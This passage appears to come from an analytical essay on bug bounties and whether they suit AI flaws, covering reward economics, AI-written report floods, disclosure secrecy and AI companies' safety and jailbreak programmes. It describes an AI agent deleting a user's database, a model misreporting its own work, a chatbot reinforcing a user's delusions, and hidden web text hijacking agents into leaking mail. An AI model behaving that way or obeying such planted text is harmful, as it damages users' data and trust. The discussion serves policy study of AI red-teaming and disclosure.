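| High merit | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) | About $16,800 |

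Google had been paying about $22,600 a month for high-severity bugs (9.88 bugs at an average of $2,291.80 each). After it raised its rewards, it paid about $115,900 a month (15.33 bugs at an average of $7,558.48 each). The extra $93,200 a month bought 5.45 more bugs, or roughly $17,100 per additional bug.

The $17,100 for each extra bug is more than twice the new average payment because Google also had to pay more for the 9.88 bugs a month it was already getting. That took about $52,000 of the additional money. The calculation assumes that the higher rewards caused the whole increase. If some of the extra bugs would have been reported anyway, the rest cost more than $17,100 each. The calculation also leaves out the staff time spent checking reports.

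Top-tier bugs had an elasticity of 7.24, which, taken literally, means a 10% rise in payment would bring in 72% more of them. But the estimate starts from about six bugs in a year and a half, so one or two more or fewer would change it a lot. The 95% interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44. Even 2.20 would be a strong response, but 7.24 is too uncertain to use for planning a budget. The high-merit estimate is also less certain than it looks, because its interval includes values well below 1.

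All these estimates use the average amount Google paid, which depends on which bugs people reported as well as on the reward table. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the reward tables had not changed. Some of the measured price increase in the main programme may also reflect more valuable bugs.

Still, $17,100 is a modest sum for Google to pay for a report of a serious flaw in its systems. Few other organisations can pay so much. The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that pays people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, has paid out just over $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. After Google raised its payments, it was spending about that much every seven or eight months on the bugs in this study.

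### Why programmes slow down

Top-tier and high-merit bugs in Google's main programme seemed to taper off in late 2025, although the total kept growing. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters may already have found many of the valuable bugs within reach.

An earlier study, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), found a similar decline across 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Rewarded discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch, then fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme gets about 40% as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many after a year. But Twitter's rate was almost constant, and the Russian social network VKontakte had its peak months after launch.

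Maillart and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. Each bug a researcher finds makes her less likely to find another in the same programme, but later bugs tend to pay more. If each discovery cuts her chance of finding another by a fifth and raises the reward by a tenth, her expected payoff falls by 12% each time (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). Eventually she can expect to earn more by moving to a new programme, where the easy bugs haven't been found yet. In the study's data, the chance of finding another bug fell faster than the reward rose, and researchers shifted from old programmes to new ones.

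A company can respond by raising its rewards, as Google did, or by bringing in new people. Maillart and colleagues favour a large and changing crowd, because each researcher's skills and habits lead to only a limited number of bugs. In their data, the number of bugs found increased more than proportionally with the number of researchers. Some of that increase may be because programmes with many bugs attract more researchers.

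Google's higher payments bought more work from very good hunters, which is useful, but did not bring in more people with different ways of looking for flaws. A statute that protects everyone could in principle attract more people, especially those who stay away for fear of a lawsuit. The Belgian figures are too limited to show whether it does.

### AI-written reports

The economics of bounties changed in 2025, when AI tools made reports very easy to write. Someone who knows little about security can give a model a program's source code and submit whatever it produces. If one success pays thousands of dollars and a failure costs nothing, sending in a hundred bad reports is a reasonable gamble, but the recipients have to read them all.

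During 2025, the bounty programme for curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, received many invalid AI-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and is still a lead developer, tried several ways to stop them, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and open-source software. He had reporters declare on a form whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

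At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and began taking them through GitHub instead of HackerOne. GitHub didn't suit its needs, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

Other programmes had similar trouble. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for OpenAI and others, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March, most of them incorrect or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports.

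The reports to curl later improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share describing real vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, while the number of reports had doubled again. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use.

Ending the bounty may have helped by driving away people who were gambling on a payout, but it can't explain why the number of reports kept rising. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had noticed the same trend. When asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

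By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg said he was spending almost all his working time on them. For each one he had to check the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared and draft a public warning. For the first time, his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

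curl's experience weakens the case for premise 3. After it stopped paying for reports, it received more than ever, including more valid ones. In June it fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single release, a record at the time, although all were of low or medium severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). Credit or curiosity may be enough to motivate people when they can find a bug with a few AI prompts.

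Money still matters, though, because somebody has to pay for the models and often for the person using them. In September an Anthropic employee, Luna Tong, used OSS Scanner, which the company had built, to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. curl paid no bounty for the discovery. An AI company can finance the search for flaws in other people's software without offering a bounty.

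### More flaws than anyone can fix

A bounty pays for information about a flaw, but that information is useful only if someone acts on it. For this reason, the Internet Bug Bounty set aside 20% of its rewards for fixing flaws and 80% for finding them. The share for fixes wasn't enough, and the programme stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. In its notice on HackerOne, it said that AI was expanding the discovery of vulnerabilities and changing the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them.

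The pause ended payments for some projects that still wanted reports. Node.js, which lets developers run JavaScript outside a browser, had relied on the programme to fund its bounties and has no budget of its own for them. It still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, according to Node.js' *discontinuing security bug bounties*.

According to company figures in The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, HackerOne received 46,947 submissions across its platform in March 2026, up 76% on the year before, and about a quarter of them, nearly 12,000, described valid, exploitable vulnerabilities. Someone had to rule out the other submissions, about 35,000 in all.

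Some reported flaws don't need urgent repair. On 5 November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg called the reports high-quality but "way too eager" to label bugs as vulnerabilities. Many described odd combinations of settings that no user had run into.

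curl's maintainers have had to ration their attention. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 and spent the month on other work and on holiday. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, although he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess and fix them, and accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit them. Only the more serious ones stay private until a fix is ready.

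Duplicate reports have also increased, since people using similar tools find similar flaws. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. In etn.se's *New problem*, Tarreau argues that keeping such flaws secret until a fix is ready has become pointless, because anyone with the same tools can find them. Duplicates also undermine the usual bounty, which pays only the first person to report a bug. If ten people find the same bug in a week, nine get nothing, and the company has paid for a report it would soon have received anyway.

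HackerOne has since joined an OpenAI initiative in which researchers also develop and test fixes for open-source projects. In *Patch the Planet*, HackerOne promises to judge success by the risk removed, not the number of reports. At least for software that an outsider can repair, this approach directs money to fixes, which are now in short supply.

### What carries over to AI flaws

Google's experience is most relevant to case (a), in which hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak a user's email. An attacker could profit from the flaw, a tester can demonstrate it by leaking a message from her own account, and many people who could find it already hunt for bounties. A large reward should persuade some of them to shift time from web servers to agents.

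Higher payment for some flaws should draw bounty hunters away from flaws that pay less. Hunters in Google's programme seem to have shifted from ordinary services to the most sensitive ones when the rewards changed. If an AI company pays well for data leaks and nothing for biased rankings, skilled testers will probably neglect bias, even if the company accepts reports about it. Its rewards would then affect both what the public learns about its models and how much.

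People who come across AI flaws by accident are more like Wang and colleagues' incidental finders. Jason Lemkin wasn't looking for bugs when Replit's agent deleted his database (b), and Allan Brooks spent weeks believing what ChatGPT told him about his mathematical theory (c). A larger bounty would not have made either man more likely to encounter the problem. It might make someone like them more willing to report it, but a modest payment would probably work nearly as well, particularly with a short form and a prompt reply. A legal right to test would add little for them, because they hadn't set out to test anything.

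Bounties are poorly suited to flaws that take systematic work to measure. To find out whether a model ranks CVs differently by name (d), a tester may have to submit thousands of them, and she may find that it treats everyone alike. That result is useful to job applicants and regulators, but a bounty pays nothing for it. The same is true of measuring how often a model misreports its work (e). A grant would pay for the work whatever the result. Google's large grant in December 2024 seems to have drawn top researchers away from its ordinary bounty, so advance payment can also influence what skilled people work on.

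Brokers also buy exploits, and for some kinds of vulnerability they offer far more than bounty programmes do, which gives companies a reason to raise their rewards. Nobody runs a comparable market in evidence that a chatbot reinforces delusions. Companies therefore have no competing offers to match, and a company that doesn't want such evidence can pay nothing without worrying that the finding will go to a criminal.

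The decline in discoveries that Maillart and colleagues found may not carry over to AI either. Discoveries in conventional software fall partly because engineers fix each bug, which leaves fewer to find. AI developers often can't remove a flaw completely, so hunters may keep reporting variants of the same jailbreak for as long as the company pays for them. A new model can also bring new flaws, which gives hunters a reason to return. An AI bounty could therefore keep receiving reports for years while the company learns less and less from them.

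The importance of scope does seem to carry over. Google added AI products to its abuse programme in 2025, and high-merit reports to its comparison programmes increased. Most of the additional reports concerned the new AI products. AI tools were spreading at the same time and other companies were starting AI bounties, so the wider scope may not explain the whole increase. But the result is consistent with the survey, in which hunters cared more about scope than about the size of the reward.

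Widening the scope is risky when reports take almost no effort to produce. Stenberg notes that AI-written reports now often include a working demonstration, so curl's maintainers can run the code to see whether the bug is real. Reports about a model's behaviour are harder to check. Anyone can generate hundreds of alarming transcripts in an afternoon, and the company may have to repeat each test many times and decide whether the behaviour is harmful. A company that accepts these reports and pays well for them encourages the flood of reports that closed curl's bounty. The simplest defence is to stop accepting the reports that take longest to check, including those about bias, bad advice and false accounts of work.

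## How bounty terms keep flaws from the public

Someone who accepts a bounty usually also accepts rules about what she may publish. These rules matter for the second half of premise 5, that reports made on company terms reach the people who need to know about a flaw. Those people might be customers who could switch off a risky feature, developers whose products share the weakness, or regulators. A company can choose not to tell any of them, whether or not it fixes the flaw.

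### Five forms of suppression

Suppression here means using a contract, a payment or control over a report to keep a flaw from outsiders who could act on the information. It ranges from a short delay to a cover-up:

- **Temporary embargo:** the finder stays silent until an agreed date.
- **Permanent confidentiality duty:** she may publish only if the company agrees, however long it takes.
- **Private programme:** the company invites selected testers, who often may not even mention that the programme exists.
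- **Rejection with silence:** the company dismisses her report, perhaps as out of scope, but still forbids her to publish it.
- **Payment to conceal an incident:** the company pays someone who has already broken in or taken data, and hides this from the victims or the authorities.

An embargo is reasonable when attackers could use the flaw and the company is working on a repair. In *The Disclosure Gap*, the pseudonymous bug hunter binreaper (2026) lists the deadlines that several organisations set outside the bounty platforms. The CERT Coordination Center publishes flaws 45 days after they are reported, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days. It buys vulnerabilities from finders but won't keep one secret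 just because the vendor doesn't want to deal with it, so it is possible to pay for reports without requiring permanent silence.

A private programme can make sense if the product is unreleased or the company has too few staff to read reports from everyone. Bassill's *Disclosure under NDA* describes researchers who agree to keep quiet for a set period and sometimes get source code and direct contact with the engineers in return. But neither an unreleased product nor a shortage of staff requires silence after the flaw has been fixed.

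A permanent duty to keep a flaw secret is justified only if the information stays dangerous. For example, a method of getting weapons instructions from a model might stay dangerous if the developer can't fix the model.

Requiring silence about a report is harder to defend when the company has rejected it. Suppose the novelist reports that a chatbot writes recruitment messages for extremists, and the company replies that its bounty doesn't cover harmful text. If the company doesn't plan to act, it doesn't need her to stay silent while it makes a repair. Duplicate reports are an exception, because the company may still be fixing the flaw that someone else reported first.

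Paying to conceal an incident can't be justified, even if the payment persuades a thief to delete stolen data. The victims can't watch for fraud if nobody tells them what happened.

### The terms on five platforms

Elazari (2018), in *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, found that companies and platforms mostly dictate the rules of bounties through layers of "take-it-or-leave-it" terms, which testers can rarely negotiate. She was mainly concerned that these terms left hackers with the legal risk instead of authorising their work. But a company that drafts the contract alone can also set the rules on publishing flaws.

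binreaper compared the terms of five platforms as they stood in March 2026.

| Platform | Whose permission the finder needs | When she may publish without it | Rejected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | The company's, in private programmes and in those that require mutual agreement | In standard programmes, after 180 days if the company gives no timetable | Confidential unless the programme agrees |
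| Bugcrowd | The company's, unless its programme rules allow publication | Never | Confidential in private programmes |
| Intigriti | The company's and Intigriti's | Never | Confidential |
| Zerocopter | Explicit permission, with no procedure for requesting it | Five years after the agreement ends | Confidential |
| YesWeHack | No procedure for requesting it | Never | Confidential |

Under its standard setting, which is the most open, HackerOne publishes a report 30 days after the company resolves the flaw, unless either side objects. But the 180-day rule may not help someone whose report the company has dismissed. In its published guidance, HackerOne tells finders not to publish reports marked "informative" or "not applicable" without checking with the programme. A company could therefore keep a real flaw private by labelling the report invalid.

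binreaper gives no example of a company doing this deliberately, but disputed rejections do happen. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), one hunter described programmes that closed valid reports as not applicable, gave no reason and ignored further comments.

A finder who publishes without permission risks losing her account. HackerOne gives a final warning for the first offence and a permanent ban for the second. Bugcrowd suspends her for one unauthorised disclosure and bans her if she has any other marks against her. A banned finder loses access to every programme on the platform, which is serious if she depends on the income. *Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens, 2022) describes bounty hunting as piecework, with payment conditions that vary greatly between companies. The report drew on more than 40 interviews with bounty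 workers and security experts, according to SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University.

Even people who don't want money may have to accept secrecy. In the 2025 talk *Everything Old Is New Again*, the technology lawyer Albert explains that companies sometimes direct outside reports to a bounty platform and accept them only from people who agree to confidentiality. In 2020, for example, the security trade magazine CSO found that PayPal's website sent everyone who wanted to report a flaw to its private HackerOne programme, which forbade publication without written approval. PayPal refused a safe harbour to anyone who reported in another way.

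PayPal's arrangement made silence a condition of legal protection. According to Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, this conflicts with ISO 29147, the international standard for vulnerability disclosure, which she co-wrote. She told CSO that the standard is meant for both receiving reports and getting guidance to the people affected. Albert wants platforms and companies to ban mandatory non-disclosure agreements, and argues that contract law already makes some of them unenforceable. A bounty hunter would need a lawyer to find out whether her own agreement is enforceable.

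### How much the public sees

Most bounty programmes are private. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) analysed more than 480,000 reports submitted to Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021. Of the 2,377 programmes that never switched between public and private, 92% were private. These private programmes received half of all reports, but 59% of the unique vulnerabilities, 66% of the unique high-priority ones and 79% of the reward money.

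Companies have good reasons to prefer private programmes. Reports to them were more likely than reports to public programmes to describe a new vulnerability, and less likely to be duplicates or invalid. The invited testers also had much better records. But Zrahia and colleagues estimate that 86 programmes each gained about six more unique vulnerabilities a week after switching from private to public, although the gain faded. Keeping a programme private can therefore mean that fewer flaws are found, as well as fewer published.

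Public programmes also publish few reports. On one large platform, 368 companies with public programmes had published 8,712 of the 83,473 reports they had resolved, or 10.4%, according to Ahmed, Lee and Deokar's *Does Public Disclosure of Vulnerabilities Affect Hacker Participation in Bug Bounty Programs?* (2023). *Cryptography Vulnerabilities on HackerOne* (2021) found that only 17 of 257 programmes on Bugcrowd had published any reports, 54 in all.

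If public programmes account for 41% of unique vulnerabilities and publish 10.4% of them, and private programmes publish none, the public can read about roughly 4% of all unique vulnerabilities reported through bounties. The 41% and 10.4% come from different datasets, and some private programmes probably do publish, so the true figure could be quite different. Many finders never ask for permission to publish, and many flaws are too minor to write up, so a low figure doesn't prove that companies refused permission.

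Companies sometimes publish reports they have dismissed. The same 2021 study collected 9,311 published reports from HackerOne, of which companies had marked nearly 1,100 "informative" or "not applicable".

The bounty reports companies publish can also mislead people about which industries are safest. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) analysed 84 public bounty reports about a type of flaw that lets one user open another's records. Only one came from a financial company. The study attributes this to cautious disclosure and regulation rather than to banks having fewer flaws.

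### Why testers accept secrecy

Secrecy doesn't seem to put off many people who already hunt for bounties. In a survey by HackerOne (2023), only 9% said non-disclosure agreements deterred them from a target, and 14% said being unable to publish did. Both figures had fallen since the previous year. HackerOne sells private programmes, so it has an interest in this result, but the independent survey by Akgul and colleagues is consistent with it. In that survey, restrictions on publishing scored 0.041 as a challenge, about a third of the score for slow or missing replies. On those scores, a hunter comparing the two would consider slow or missing replies the bigger problem about three-quarters of the time.

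Yet hunters ranked the ability to view published vulnerabilities third among the useful features of a platform, and 18 of the 24 interviewees learned from such reports. Publication therefore benefits everyone in the field a little, but few hunters will refuse a payment to get a report published, so a company that insists on secrecy loses few testers.

The surveys also leave out people who refuse to work under these terms. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero wrote in 2019 that he would not agree to any terms before reporting a vulnerability, according to CSO.

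Findings by Ahmed and colleagues give companies another reason to keep reports private. After a company published a larger share of its reports, hunters found fewer new vulnerabilities in its products. Experienced hunters became less successful, while novices were unaffected. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that published examples keep hunters focused on familiar kinds of flaws.

The study controlled for lasting differences between companies and for changes across the platform over time, but other explanations remain possible. For example, a company may publish more once its programme has matured and the easy flaws have gone. Even if secrecy does help a company find more flaws, customers affected by the flaws it already knows about still need a warning.

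### Turning down the money

In 2019, Jonathan Leitschuh found a flaw in Zoom's Mac app that let a website turn on a visitor's camera by joining them to a video call. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd if he signed a non-disclosure agreement. According to CSO, he declined, gave Zoom the usual 90 days to fix the flaw, and published when it still hadn't shipped a proper fix. Zoom fixed the flaw after the bad publicity.

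Before that, Zoom had disagreed with Leitschuh about how serious the flaw was and decided not to change how its software worked. The blogger mjg59 points out that if Leitschuh had taken the money, Zoom's low severity rating would have stood and users would presumably never have heard of the flaw.

Kevin Finisterre, who found a data exposure at the drone maker DJI, turned down a larger sum, $30,000, because DJI wanted him to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These two cases show that a finder can sometimes keep the right to publish by refusing the bounty. They can't show how often finders accept these terms, because those who do usually can't talk about it.

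### Uber's payment

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had downloaded its data and demanded money. The data included details of about 57 million passengers and drivers, and some 600,000 driving licence numbers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bounty programme on HackerOne and had them sign non-disclosure agreements, which falsely stated that they had taken no data. The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, but Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, hid the new breach from the agency. The public found out a year later, when Uber had a new chief executive.

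In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan had argued that there was no felony to conceal, because the agreements authorised the hackers' access after the event. The court replied that under the CFAA, a company can't authorise access retroactively. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe*, argues that this threatens researchers who find a flaw in good faith and report it afterwards. The concern is reasonable for people who test without permission, because the company can't undo a possible offence by forgiving them later. A company can avoid this problem by publishing a safe harbour that authorises the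 testing before it begins.

The conviction doesn't make ordinary bounty secrecy illegal, because Sullivan's crime was hiding from a regulator that data had been stolen, and the hackers were extortionists. But the case shows that a bounty programme can be used to disguise a payment to extortionists, since it already has a way to pay strangers and standard confidentiality terms.

### Whether publication speeds up repairs

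Companies have a financial reason to delay repairs. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) explains that writing and distributing a patch quickly is expensive, and that publishing a flaw alerts attackers. Vendors therefore tend to prefer slow patches and little disclosure, although users would usually be better off with a faster fix and a warning.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a vulnerability became public, a vendor that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if the chance of a patch were 1% each day while the flaw was secret, the average wait would be 100 days. If publication raised the chance to 2.5%, the wait would fall to 40 days.

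This result concerns flaws that were already public, when vendors also had to worry about attackers who had read about them, so it doesn't directly measure how a deadline affects a flaw that is still secret. The two kinds of flaw may also differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to fix. Still, a vendor that expects publication on a fixed date has a reason to fix the flaw before then, and a permanent confidentiality duty removes that reason. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, repeats a point he first made in 2007, that private reporting works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

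Control over disclosure may affect how many flaws a product has when it goes on sale. In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, a vendor with a bounty programme releases its software earlier and with more bugs. It can do this because ethical hackers will find some of the bugs and must coordinate disclosure with the vendor. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions. Ellis and Stevens raise a similar concern, that badly designed bounties can support a business model of rapid releases and "perpetual beta".

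### Secrecy in AI bounties

AI companies' private bounties can bar participants from disclosing the flaws they find. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards put all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. A participant who got past the safeguards therefore couldn't even say publicly that she had done so.

Anthropic's general disclosure policy, which covers technical vulnerabilities, is more open in principle. CyberScoop quotes it as fully supporting researchers' "right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and asking only to coordinate the timing. But the policy tells researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability without notice from Anthropic. Without a deadline for that notice, this rule could work as a veto rather than a temporary embargo, even if the company doesn't intend it to.

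Anthropic's policy excludes tests of model behaviour, so someone who emails the company a jailbreak hasn't clearly accepted its rule on publication. But the company hasn't clearly promised not to sue her either, so she may have to rely on its restraint if she publishes.

### Better terms for embedded assessors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outside organisations that work inside the companies as assessors much better publication rights than bounty hunters usually get. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

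OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Both arrangements are closer to an embargo than to a permanent duty of secrecy, since neither company can refuse publication outright. Much depends on how the companies interpret the exceptions. "Confidential information" could mean a training method that competitors would copy, or include an embarrassing failure rate that the company has never released. A request for a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but an assessor that hopes to renew its access may find it hard to refuse. Readers could judge the redactions better if each published report marked and explained them.

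The assessors get these terms partly because the companies want credible outside opinions, and a report that a company could veto would have little credibility. A bug hunter who reports one flaw has no such leverage. The companies also choose the assessors and agree with them on what to examine, so the terms don't help someone who finds a flaw outside these arrangements.

### The danger of publishing a jailbreak

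Companies have the strongest case for secrecy when a flaw lets a model produce dangerous content. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. If she posts it, people without the skill to find it can use it. Engineers may take a long time to block it and may never block every variation. The prompt may also work on other companies' models, including downloadable ones that nobody can recall.

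An ordinary 90-day disclosure deadline could do harm here, because the danger may not be over by then. It is reasonable to keep the working prompt and the model's answer secret for as long as an attacker could use them.

OpenAI's 2025 terms went further than this requires. The tester could have told the public, including customers and regulators, that the safeguard had failed, roughly how long it took to defeat and whether the company had fixed it, without revealing the prompt. The tester would still have needed to be careful with some details, because naming an unusual technique could show attackers where to look.

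Secrecy can also leave other companies' models exposed. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, the finder's agreement may prevent her from warning the competitor. An exception for confidential reports to other developers, or to a public body that coordinates such reports, would reduce the danger without making the prompt public. It would also let someone outside the company check how serious the flaw is.

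### Flaws that give an attacker little

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for most of the five test cases. The exception is case (a), in which hidden text makes an agent leak a user's mail. An attacker could copy the hidden text, so an embargo makes sense while the company restricts the agent's access. But other agents may share the weakness, and their developers and users need to hear about it eventually.

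An agent that deletes a user's data without any attacker involved could do the same to other users. Publishing the flaw lets them make backups or withdraw the agent's permission to delete files. If a tester finds a phrase that reliably triggers the deletion, she can publish the warning and withhold the phrase for a while.

An attacker would learn little from a public report that a chatbot reinforces a delusion. Publishing a transcript could harm the person in it, though, so the finder should get that person's permission or remove identifying details. The company might also worry that an alarming story would frighten people who use the chatbot safely. That is a reason to describe the evidence carefully, but families need the information to recognize warning signs.

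Publishing evidence that a model ranks CVs differently by name (d) could help a few applicants unfairly improve their ranking by changing their names. Keeping it secret would do far more harm, because rejected applicants wouldn't know that they might have a legal claim, and employers might keep using the tool. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, notes that companies being tested on bounty platforms typically have a right of non-disclosure. If a company kept that right in a bounty for bias, it could pay for evidence of discrimination and then withhold it from the people discriminated against.

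A model that misreports its own work (e) mostly endangers people who believe it. If its error rate were published, they would know how carefully to check its claims. The exact test questions may deserve to be kept confidential for a time, since developers could train a model to pass them without making it more honest, but that reason doesn't apply to the error rate.

For (b) to (e), a short notice period would usually be enough for the company to correct mistakes in the report and prepare advice for users. Its length shouldn't depend on when the flaw is fixed, because users can often protect themselves before then.

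Someone who relies on a statute instead of a bounty is freer to publish, because she hasn't agreed to a bounty contract. The statute may still restrict her, as Belgium's does by requiring the national centre's consent to publish. A Belgian tester could probably publish (c) to (e) without that consent, since the procedure is for vulnerabilities, but the law wouldn't protect her if the company objected.

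## What AI companies' bounties pay for and leave out

Premise 4 is that companies accept reports of the flaws that matter to the public. The scope of a company's bounty is a good test of this premise, because the company has to decide in advance which flaws it wants to hear about.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", because outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. This was a slight overstatement, because Anthropic was already paying some invited researchers. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had bounties for AI flaws, though the main programmes left out bias.

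### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty on Bugcrowd for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff can move reports between this programme and the company's older security bounty. OpenAI (2026) lists what it will pay for, starting with its agents.

One rule for agents covers hijacking, in which text written by an attacker takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time.

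This threshold makes reports easy to check. A reviewer who tries an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once if it works half the time, but only a 23% chance if it works one time in 20. An unreliable attack can still be dangerous, though. Someone who sends the one-in-20 attack to 10,000 people's agents can expect to hijack 500 of them.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high. It also quotes a more flexible rule from OpenAI's programme, which accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that they aren't a fluke. A tester whose attack works one time in 20 therefore can't be sure whether it qualifies.

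OpenAI also pays for reports that one of its agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. A broader rule covers any other potentially harmful action by an agent, if the report shows "plausible and material harm". Some of these agents connect to email, databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol standard. Anyone testing these connections must obey those services' terms.

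The remaining categories protect OpenAI more directly. It pays for reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and of vulnerabilities that expose other company secrets. It also pays for reports of ways to get round its account controls, such as defeating the checks that block automated sign-ups or evading a ban.

OpenAI's bounty programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples include making a model use rude language or repeat information easily found with a search engine. According to the forum essay, the programme's rules describe content problems as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

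OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories, case by case, if it creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A chatbot that gives people in one country the wrong emergency number might qualify, since a caller could die and OpenAI could correct the number. The novelist whose chatbot wrote a recruitment message for extremists would find it harder to get a reward, because the harm depends on what somebody does with the message and the remedy may be to retrain the model.

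The programme's general conditions are stricter still. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that an attacker must be able to abuse the issue to cause material harm, and that OpenAI must be able to address it through a clear set of steps. The company said it could not reward "requests for general product improvements". OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention an attacker in its broad rule on harmful agent actions, but if the attacker requirement applies there too, an agent that does serious damage by accident is out of scope.

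OpenAI's announcement gives no reward amounts, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which drew on the programme's rules, reports a maximum of $7,500. To earn the maximum, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommend clear steps to deal with it. OpenAI has discretion over the amount. The company's security bounty pays up to $100,000.

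Few people have earned anything from the safety programme. A few days after the launch, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported two rewards, averaging $500. The security bounty, which opened in 2023, had paid for 417 bugs by then, with a recent average of $591. The forum essay later counted six safety rewards, with an average of $250, the programme's minimum, over the previous three months. If the first two averaged $500 and the other four $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in safety rewards.

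According to the essay, the total is most likely low because OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but it could also be because too few people know about the programme or because OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI hasn't published the number of submissions or its reasons for rejecting them, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### Jailbreak bounties for selected testers

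Companies pay for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, usually in private programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry questions without setting off the company's moderation. The first team to manage it with several prompts would win $10,000, and partial successes could earn smaller amounts.

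In July 2026, OpenAI turned a later version of this bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The programme covers GPT-5.6 onwards, and OpenAI (2026) also applied the higher reward to GPT-5.5 until its testing ended on 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Applicants must also already have a ChatGPT account, which could exclude a skilled tester whom OpenAI has banned for jailbreaking.

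OpenAI has not published any results from its biology bounties, such as how many people took part, how many succeeded or how much it paid in total. It may have doubled the reward because the safeguards had become harder to defeat, or because it wanted more or better applicants.

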